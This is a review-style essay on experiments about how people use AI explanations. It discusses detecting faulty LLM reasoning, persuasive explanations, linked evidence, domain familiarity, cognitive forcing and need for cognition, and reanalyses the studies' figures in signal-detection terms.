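A reader who can't check an answer may still notice that the reasoning is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of fault into the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. Flagging faulty reasoning counted as a hit, and flagging sound reasoning counted as a false alarm.

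| Reasoning | Flagged as faulty | Sensitivity | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

People were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other faults. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should be there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which is often a reasonable assumption in ordinary conversation. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models.

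Faulty reasoning lowered trust only among readers who noticed the fault. Their average trust rating was 1.99. Readers who missed the fault trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning, with averages of 3.12 and 3.23.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words like "definitely" or "perhaps". People flagged 50 per cent of the hedged chains, 47 per cent of the neutral ones and 41 per cent of the confident ones. Park and colleagues take this to mean that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these figures apparently include sound chains as well as faulty ones, because they average 46 per cent, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48) and well below the average for the faulty kinds (58). If confident wording makes people flag fewer chains of both sorts, it makes them more reluctant to flag but perhaps no worse at telling faulty chains from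 sound ones. Readers would miss more faulty chains either way, but the remedy might differ.

Layout may matter as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. All the chains of reasoning reached the right final answer, and the researchers inserted one error into some of them for participants to find.

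| Format | Preferred overall | Sound chains flagged | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

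The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, while plain text was the best. Lim and colleagues suggest that visible structure makes reasoning look easier to check than it is. The gap in locating errors, 95.5 against 57.1 per cent, is large enough to take seriously. The gap in false alarms, 7.7 against 19.2 per cent, is too small for that because each person judged each format only once in this task, so it amounts to a handful of judgements. The formats also came from different instructions to the model, so length or wording may explain some of the difference.

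### Text written to convince

If fluent reasoning persuades people, a model told to be persuasive might harm their judgement more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and the rest also read a supporting paragraph that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

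Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. Readers relied on the machine significantly more when they saw the neutral paragraph, which gave reasons without trying to persuade, than when they saw the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive paragraph had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive paragraph had less effect than either, perhaps because its exaggerated and sometimes manipulative language put readers off.

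An exploratory analysis indicated that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise too. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they were right, but this feedback alone did not make the explanations informative. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations fail mainly because people never learn to use them, although 20 decisions with feedback is not much practice.

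Different kinds of explanation may persuade different readers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw a machine's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the explanation was a text, people without experience of AI who had first chosen correctly switched to a wrong suggestion in 73 per cent of cases. Bar charts misled people with experience of AI most often, in 59 per cent of cases.

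### Sources and evidence

Readers had little to compare these machine-generated explanations with. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to outside sources would help. They chose twelve yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each of 308 participants answered eight of them with help from an invented system called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with a supporting explanation, links, both or neither.

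Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the links improved sensitivity, while the explanations at least shifted bias.

The explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve written for wrong answers did so, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. In an earlier round of interviews, ChatGPT had told a participant that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city has hosted them twice. The participant could not have seen that contradiction if ChatGPT had only answered "yes". Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in the models' output, so the explanations that contained them may have differed from the others in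 further ways.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that Kim's participants clicked on a link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. They suspect that the sources' reputation influenced participants more than their content did. But reputation should make right and wrong answers equally credible, so it doesn't easily explain why participants relied less on wrong ones. More likely, the minority who clicked found the errors.

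Warren and colleagues put evidence on the same screen to make it easier to consult. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could click to open two documents. One group got only this, a second also got a written explanation of the verdict, and a third also got a written explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then either used the verdict or asked for more research.

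| Written explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Sensitivity | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

Sensitivity, again calculated from the acceptance rates, was nearly the same in all three groups. The written explanations neither helped people discriminate nor reliably changed how often they used the verdicts. People with a written explanation opened fewer documents but made decisions of about the same quality, so the explanation may have worked as a fair summary for them. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation.

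Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants could also reject a verdict without accepting the opposite one, and the option of asking for more research may have made them more cautious than a forced choice would have.

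A model can write a plausible argument for either verdict, but it can't change what the documents contain. This difference from most of the explanations above probably matters. The same may be true of the law-school questions on which ChatGPT-5's explanations raised both agreement and error recovery, because readers could check each comment against the text of the question.

### If the machine is nearly always right

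Persuasion might still be harmless, or even useful, if the machine is rarely wrong. Palod and colleagues partly accept this. They made half of their answers wrong because people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect machine are right most of the time, which makes every explanation look good.

Evidence suggests that people often accept too little advice from machines. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of news headlines. The machines were right 77 per cent of the time. When a machine contradicted someone, the person switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of cases where it was right, and in 20 per cent of cases where it was wrong.

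The researchers compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees the machine's advice. A person and the machine judge each case separately, and when they disagree, a second person decides. The second person sided with the machine in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. On these figures, sensitivity is nearly the same for people who receive advice (0.43) and for the procedure (0.48), but the bias moves from 0.63 to −0.31. Overall accuracy rose by about 4.5 points, nearly all of it because people sided with the machine more often. A persuasive explanation might in principle have the same effect.

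Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, however. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for where to put the threshold when they are not. In simplified form, a person should reject an answer when the evidence against it is stronger than

(share of answers right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right answer ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

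Evidence has a strength of 10 if it is ten times as likely to turn up with a wrong answer as with a right one. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold for overruling it is 99, and the person should almost never do so. If accepting a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 0.1. The person should then accept an answer only if the evidence is at least ten times as likely to turn up with a right answer as with a wrong one, even though 99 answers in 100 are right.

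Palod's results allow a rough test. People who read only an argument for the answer accepted 7.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 11.5 points more of the wrong ones than people who read arguments for both sides. Which format is better depends on how accurate the machine is and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The table shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer has to be for two-sided arguments to be the better choice.

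| Machine's accuracy | Two-sided arguments are better if accepting a wrong answer is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 12 |
| 99% | 63 |
| 99.9% | 630 |

If a bank earns 1,000 on a good loan and loses 10,000 on a bad one, a bad loan loses 10 times what a good one earns. When 95 per cent of the machine's recommendations to lend are right, the bank does slightly better with the persuasive explanation. For a hospital pharmacist who checks a machine's doses, a needless query takes a few minutes, but a wrong dose can kill. The harm from accepting a wrong dose is therefore far more than 630 times the benefit of accepting a right one, and above that threshold the persuasive explanation does harm even if only one dose in a thousand is wrong. These figures assume that people would accept answers at the rates Palod and colleagues measured with a much worse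 machine, and those rates are uncertain. But only a very large error in the thresholds would change the result for the pharmacist.

The pharmacist needs to know how accurate the machine is for the kind of patient being treated. A machine may be right about 99 per cent of doses overall but only 80 per cent of doses for premature babies, for whom the threshold is 2.5 rather than 63. A persuasive explanation makes the pharmacist more likely to accept the machine's dose, whether or not the patient is a premature baby.

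If people are too reluctant to accept a machine's answers, an organisation can tell them how often the machine is right about similar cases. That gives them a reason to accept more of its answers, and the figure will fall if the machine gets worse. A paragraph arguing for an answer may be just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

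## How familiarity with the subject changes what an explanation does

A pharmacist who knows the usual dose of a drug for premature babies can reject a fluent argument for ten times that amount, but a colleague who doesn't know it has only the argument to go on. Readers can find a fault in an explanation only if they have something to compare it with. The obvious source is domain familiarity, which is what a person already knows about the subject of the decision.

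Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) uses "intuition" for the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision from their knowledge, experience, instinct or pattern recognition. Its example is a radiologist who knows where to look on an X-ray and may quickly form an opinion.

An expert radiologist might catch a machine's error because its heatmap highlights a rib instead of the lung. She might also catch it by finding the tumour herself, without any help from the heatmap. If experts mostly catch errors by doing the task themselves, their success is little evidence of whether explanations help. In many experiments, researchers can't tell which way the experts caught the errors.

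### Three kinds of knowledge

Studies often compare "experts" with "novices" without specifying what the experts know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) separates knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. In the loan example, a loan officer knows that a seasonal worker's income varies over the year. A statistician knows that low income and missed payments tend to go together, so their effects on the decision can be divided in more than one way. An AI engineer knows that the attribution compares the applicant with an average one. The statistician and the engineer are less likely than the officer to misread the explanation, but only the officer can see that the machine has misjudged this applicant.

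The three groups also want different things. In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people who knew the subject relied less on explanations of single outputs because they could often decide from the raw data. They cared more about how the system worked overall. Data analysts wanted to control each step of the analysis. AI experts asked how developers had trained and tested the model.

Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for, and most studies measured knowledge by asking people to rate their own. The effect of knowledge is also hard to separate from that of motivation. The four studies that found no automation bias, a habit of trusting the machine over one's own judgement, all gave domain experts realistic tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that did find it used crowd workers who were paid for tasks in which they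 had no stake. Specialists may check a machine more carefully because they know more, or because the work matters to them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

One way to avoid these problems is to give the same people a familiar and an unfamiliar version of one task. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), 96 native English speakers judged how a neural network had classified handwritten digits, some in ordinary Arabic numerals and others in the Kannada script of southern India. Because everyone judged both, differences between people in motivation or knowledge of AI can't explain the results.

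Participants first saw a typical image of each digit with its label. They then judged 21 digits in each script. The network had classified 12 of the 21 correctly and 9 wrongly. The explanation was always three similar images from the network's training data. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the network's answer was correct, and how helpful the explanation was.

| | Arabic digits | Kannada digits |
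|---|---|---|
| Right answers recognised as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Time per right answer (seconds) | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Time per wrong answer (seconds) | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Helpfulness for right answers (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages apparently leave out ratings in the middle of the scale. If so, people who gave a definite rating to a Kannada error called it correct more often than not. Signal detection sensitivity was about 3.4 for the Arabic digits and 1.1 for the Kannada digits. The bias towards accepting was, if anything, slightly weaker for Kannada, so unfamiliarity made people worse at telling correct outputs from errors without making them more trusting.

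People spent as long on the unfamiliar errors as on the familiar ones, so haste doesn't explain the difference. Ford and Keane think people lacked a sense of how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit. An English reader knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. Three similar images don't show a newcomer how much a digit can vary in this way.

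The helpfulness ratings seem to reflect how easy the judgement was. People rated explanations highest for correct Arabic digits, where they needed them least.

Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations failed to help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script. Their design can't show this, because everyone saw explanations. People detected 77 per cent of the errors in Arabic digits, but without the similar images they might have detected just as many, or far fewer. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that did include a group without explanations, though only for Arabic digits. The explanations made people rate the network's errors as less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors. People therefore probably did better on the familiar digits because they could read them.

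### Reoffending and forest cover

In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin had 782 participants predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 predict whether an area's main trees were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 per cent said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the machine's, and predicted again. A control group saw no explanation, and four other groups each saw a different type: the general importance of each feature, a feature attribution for the case, similar cases, or a counterfactual.

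The researchers looked for three benefits: better understanding of the model, awareness of when it was uncertain, and trust that matched its reliability. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations provided none of these on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature attributions provided more of them, but counterfactuals did not seem to improve the match between trust and reliability. A later article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with the same general pattern and finds that the attributions kept their advantage when the model was complex.

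Compared with the digits, this is better evidence that familiarity changes what an explanation does. But crime and forests differ in many ways besides familiarity, and people who feel knowledgeable about crime may not be able to predict it. Someone who believes that young defendants usually reoffend can compare an attribution with that belief whether or not the belief is true.

People seem to compare a model's explanations with what they already know. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested the effects of changing a model's explanations during an update, in one setting that people knew more about and one they knew less about. The changes could alter people's trust in the model, partly through how well the explanations seemed to fit what they already knew, but didn't affect how readily they adopted its recommendations.

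### Inspectors and radiologists

Explanations should be more likely to help experts who are doing something close to their usual work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory and 113 American radiologists. The factory workers looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards, and the radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a machine's score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the score.

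Anyone who approved every image would have been right 86 per cent of the time, so Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and sound images. The table also includes sensitivity and bias, calculated from how often people followed and overruled the machine.

| | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
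|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sensitivity | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bias | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

The heatmaps made the inspectors much better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and 73.1 per cent of the inspectors who had heatmaps outperformed the machine working alone. Among the radiologists, the heatmaps mainly increased willingness to accept whatever the machine predicted. This still raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy, because the machine was usually right and the radiologists had been overruling it too often. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, compared with 71.4 per cent for the machine.

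The figures for wrong predictions come from very few images. The machine's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five circuit boards and five X-rays. By the same calculation, the inspectors with heatmaps accepted a wrong prediction in 4 of 130 cases, and those without heatmaps did so in 15 of 110. The radiologists' drop in overruling, from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent, could be due to chance or to one or two unusual X-rays.

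Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to work by letting experts check the machine against their own knowledge. But when they repeated the factory task with untrained crowd workers, the heatmaps helped almost as much. Balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points for the crowd workers and 7.7 for the inspectors, while the share of defects found rose by 11.3 points for the crowd workers and 11.0 for the inspectors.

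A likely reason is that the inspection screen also showed a faultless board. Someone who has never worked in a factory can compare the highlighted spot in both pictures and see that a component is missing, without an expert's memory of what the board should look like. The radiologists had no picture of the same chest without a lesion, so they had to rely on their general knowledge of lungs.

Other clinical experiments have had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, according to Senoner and colleagues. They suggest that participants trusted the machine less because they also saw a deliberately biased version of it. Gaube and colleagues, also in 2023, found that physicians who weren't specialists in the task benefited from correct, explained advice on X-rays. The explanations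 were annotations drawn by human experts, so the result may not apply to machine-generated heatmaps.

### Wrong explanations for right and wrong birds

An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, and a reader who knows the subject should be more likely to notice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 136 people. They used a bird identification test to class 83 as experts and 53 as non-experts. Participants then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with a machine's answer and explanation. The machine identified six of the 12 correctly.

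The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's appearance or the three most similar photographs in the training data. Half of the explanations were incorrect, meaning they didn't match the species the machine had named. For example, the machine correctly identified a Nashville warbler but showed photographs of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. An explanation for a wrong answer could still count as correct if all three photographs showed the species the machine had wrongly named.

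Working alone, the non-experts identified 6 to 8 per cent of the birds, so they gained a great deal from a machine that was right half the time. They identified 49 per cent with correct explanations, 43 per cent with incorrect written ones and 37 per cent with incorrect photographs. The incorrect photographs did harm mainly by leading non-experts to reject the machine's right answers. Someone who sees three birds that look nothing like the warbler has a reason to doubt the machine, but doesn't know enough to see that its answer is right anyway.

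Experts' accuracy rose from 46–48 per cent alone to 55–57 per cent with the machine, which was higher than either achieved separately. But experts could still be misled by photographs that all matched a wrong answer. When an expert had first named the right species and the machine then named a wrong one, the expert kept the right answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs didn't match the machine's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if all three did. Sentences had no clear effect of this kind.

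These experts were therefore using the explanations, which often misled them. Morrison and colleagues suggest that three matching photographs make the answer look certain. A radiologist who sees three past cases with the same diagnosis could make the same mistake, because the cases show only that the machine's answer is consistent with its own records.

The corresponding comparison for non-experts is not very informative, because those who saw photographs had identified only about 25 of 300 birds correctly on their first try and so had few right answers to abandon. Nobody in the experiment saw the machine's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the experts would have done even better without one.

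Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) appear to analyze the same 136 people again in *Imperfections of XAI*. They found that experts adopted right answers more often with photographs than with sentences, while non-experts did so more often with sentences. They think photographs may make the task harder for non-experts, who have to identify the birds in the examples as well as the original bird.

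A wrong explanation may also do harm after people stop using the machine. Baer and colleagues describe a follow-up to the bird experiment. People classified architectural styles, and incorrect written explanations made them less accurate both with the machine and when they later worked alone. Beginners are probably most at risk, because they may treat the explanation as a lesson.

### Tutors who trusted themselves

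Professional experience can also lead people to reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a recruitment site to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. By the study's standard, good praise is specific and credits effort instead of ability. Everyone received the same short training, then judged 20 items in each of five conditions. In four of them, they saw GPT-4's verdict, alone or with explanations. The verdict was right 80 per cent of the time.

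| What people saw | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: others | Right verdicts accepted: tutors | Right verdicts accepted: others | Wrong verdicts accepted: tutors | Wrong verdicts accepted: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 69.6% | 71.4% | | | | |
| Verdict alone | 70.3% | 74.2% | 79.4% | 86.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| With written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 84.4% | 88.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
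| With highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| With both | 72.9% | 76.8% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

The tutors accepted fewer verdicts, both right and wrong, and so gained less from a machine that was usually right. Sensitivity was low for both groups in every condition, between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the explanations did not noticeably improve it. Written reasons made people accept more right and more wrong verdicts. People also spent longer on items with written reasons, 10 to 12 seconds compared with 6 to 7 seconds when they saw the verdict alone.

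Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise. But the tutors did no better than the others without the machine, so it is doubtful that they were experts at this task. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The experiment may show what happens when people discount advice because they feel knowledgeable, even though they know no more than anyone else.

### Separating the explanation from the expertise

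To find out whether familiarity makes explanations more useful, an experiment has to include both people who know the subject and people who don't. Some people in each group must see the machine's answer with an explanation, and others must see the answer alone. The question is how much larger the explanation's benefit to accuracy is for people who know the subject:

extra benefit = benefit for people who know the subject − benefit for people who don't

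Experts who can solve the task unaided will do well with or without an explanation, so this skill mostly doesn't affect the difference in performance between the two conditions. The factory experiment and the tutoring study allow a rough estimate of that difference.

| Task and explanation | Benefit for specialists (points) | Benefit for others (points) | Extra benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
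| Circuit boards, heatmap | 7.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Praise, written reasons | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Praise, highlighted words | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Praise, both | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

These differences are not good evidence that familiarity makes explanations more useful, but they don't rule it out, since the 95 per cent interval for the circuit boards runs from about −4 to 7 points. The faultless board shown on the screen may have given untrained people the knowledge they lacked, and the tutors had no measurable advantage in knowledge to begin with.

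A stronger test would randomly assign who learns the subject. Researchers could teach a random half of a group of English speakers to read Kannada digits, then have everyone judge the network's answers, some with similar images and some without. The two halves would differ only in their training, whereas inspectors and crowd workers also differ in age, pay and interest in the task. The researchers should analyse the network's errors separately, in case the similar images merely persuade people to accept its answers, right or wrong.

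Researchers should also measure how well people read digits without the machine's help, using different images from those shown with its answers. The experiment with apartment prices found that people who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's may correct its mistakes better, so asking for a first answer every time could hide the effect of the explanation.

The amount of training would be worth varying too. A beginner can't recognise a fault even when an explanation points to it, and a fluent reader will usually see it without help. Explanations may be most useful to people in between, who know enough to recognise a fault but not enough to find it quickly. The entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues gives a hint of this, since three of the four kinds of explanation helped most among people who thought they could solve the problem with more time.

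## How thinking ability and willingness to think change what an explanation does

A loan officer who knows the business well enough to recognise a faulty explanation still has to read it and work out what it implies. Suppose the bank's system tells a refused applicant that 5,000 more in income would have been enough, and the officer can check this against the formula. The sum is 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 2 + 4 = 5, so the claim is right. One officer may be unable to do that sum, another could do it but doesn't bother, and a third would normally check but has forty files to finish by five o'clock. A simpler explanation might help the first and a prompt might help the second, but the third needs more time.

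These officers differ in ability, disposition and load. Ability includes numeracy, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and reflection (questioning a tempting first answer). The disposition researchers usually measure is need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Load is the mental effort a task demands at the time.

Willingness to think is easy to measure. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked people how well six statements described them, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Although the title refers to "capabilities", the questionnaire measures what people enjoy, and someone can enjoy hard problems without being good at them. The four experiments on need for cognition described below include no test of numeracy, reflection or working memory, so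 they can't distinguish willingness to think from ability.

### What makes an explanation hard work

Some explanations take more effort to follow than others. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured this with invented rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. A set of rules might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and then state which foods the alien wants on a windy weekend. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

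*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a second experiment, which added two tasks. In one, people worked out a recommendation themselves (forward simulation). In the other, they judged whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how each change to the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

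| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues (seconds) | Lage and colleagues (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Writing the concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

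New concepts slowed people down the most in both experiments. Repetition had a small effect, which could have been chance in the later experiment. People were faster when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time than when they had to look up "windy", although the researchers had expected names to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that one long line may be easier to use than two short ones that refer to each other.

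This doesn't mean that a bank should avoid naming concepts. Every puzzle concerned a new alien, so people never had time to get used to a name. An officer who sees the category "stable employment" in every file has to learn it only once.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy in the later experiment. In the earlier one, accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer, and in the medicine version it rose slightly with more new concepts. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found the rules hard could take longer instead of making mistakes. Lage and colleagues saw much lower accuracy in pilot studies with time limits, and the officer with forty files is also short of time.

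People also took 9 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed fact than when working out a recommendation. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have to change faces the harder task, unless the explanation answers that question directly.

These figures describe people who were able and willing to do the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis. Nearly all of the other 533 had failed the practice questions. Many were probably clicking through to get paid, but some may have tried and failed to follow the rules. Those 533 would have been the most interesting participants for a study of how explanations work for different people.

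### Making people think first

If people skip explanations because reading them takes effort, a designer can make skipping harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed an idea from medicine called cognitive forcing, or interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. In hospitals, this can be a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had little carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

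Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One version of this design added a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. Results did not differ significantly among these three designs, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
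|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing made people much better at catching the AI's errors, though still worse than people who had never seen its suggestions. It didn't improve results over all meals, because people also followed the AI less when it was right. The averages imply that, in meals where the AI was right, people found the main source about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. Forcing seems to have made people slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as less inclined to accept suggestions in general. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, and the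 bias towards accepting shrank from about −0.5 to −0.2.

The explanations may have contributed little to this. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw explanations, so forcing might have worked just as well without explanations. People who have to wait or answer first may simply look harder at the meal.

Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants into halves by need for cognition, using four questions, and concluded that forcing helped the keener half more. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

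| | Keener half, shown at once | Keener half, forcing | Less keen half, shown at once | Less keen half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Picked another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Whole decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Both halves became much better at finding the main source, by 21 and 17 points. The conclusion rests mainly on the whole decision, where the keener half showed a statistically significant improvement (9 points) and the other half did not (3 points). That doesn't establish that the improvements differed, because the 6-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 8 points. Confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 800 people.

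The less keen half followed the AI's errors less often in both designs, but they more often picked an ingredient that was neither the AI's choice nor the right one. The keener half did far better over all meals, so measuring only overreliance would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

### Explanations without recommendations

A stricter way to make people use an explanation is to leave out the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tried this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with whatever help the design offered, and the third without help, which showed whether they had learned the fact.

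The researchers measured progress as the share of a person's initial errors that disappeared. Someone who went from 60 to 70 per cent correct scored 0.25. If accuracy fell, the score was minus the share of right answers lost. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback without AI. One gave only a verdict of "correct" or "not quite", and the other added an explanation.

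| AI help | Progress while helped | Learning from AI help | Learning from verdict alone | Learning from explained verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers at the time, but only one taught them more than a verdict alone did. In that form, the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, and people had to work out which meal the explanation favoured. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same result.

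Answering first didn't help people learn, although it had reduced overreliance in the carbohydrate experiment, as had other designs. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first makes people consult their own knowledge more, without making them combine it with the explanation. If so, a design can protect people from a machine's errors even when people mostly don't read the explanation. Yet people did learn when they answered first and then received a verdict with an explanation. Perhaps they paid more attention because they found out whether they had been right, or because the verdict didn't come from an AI.

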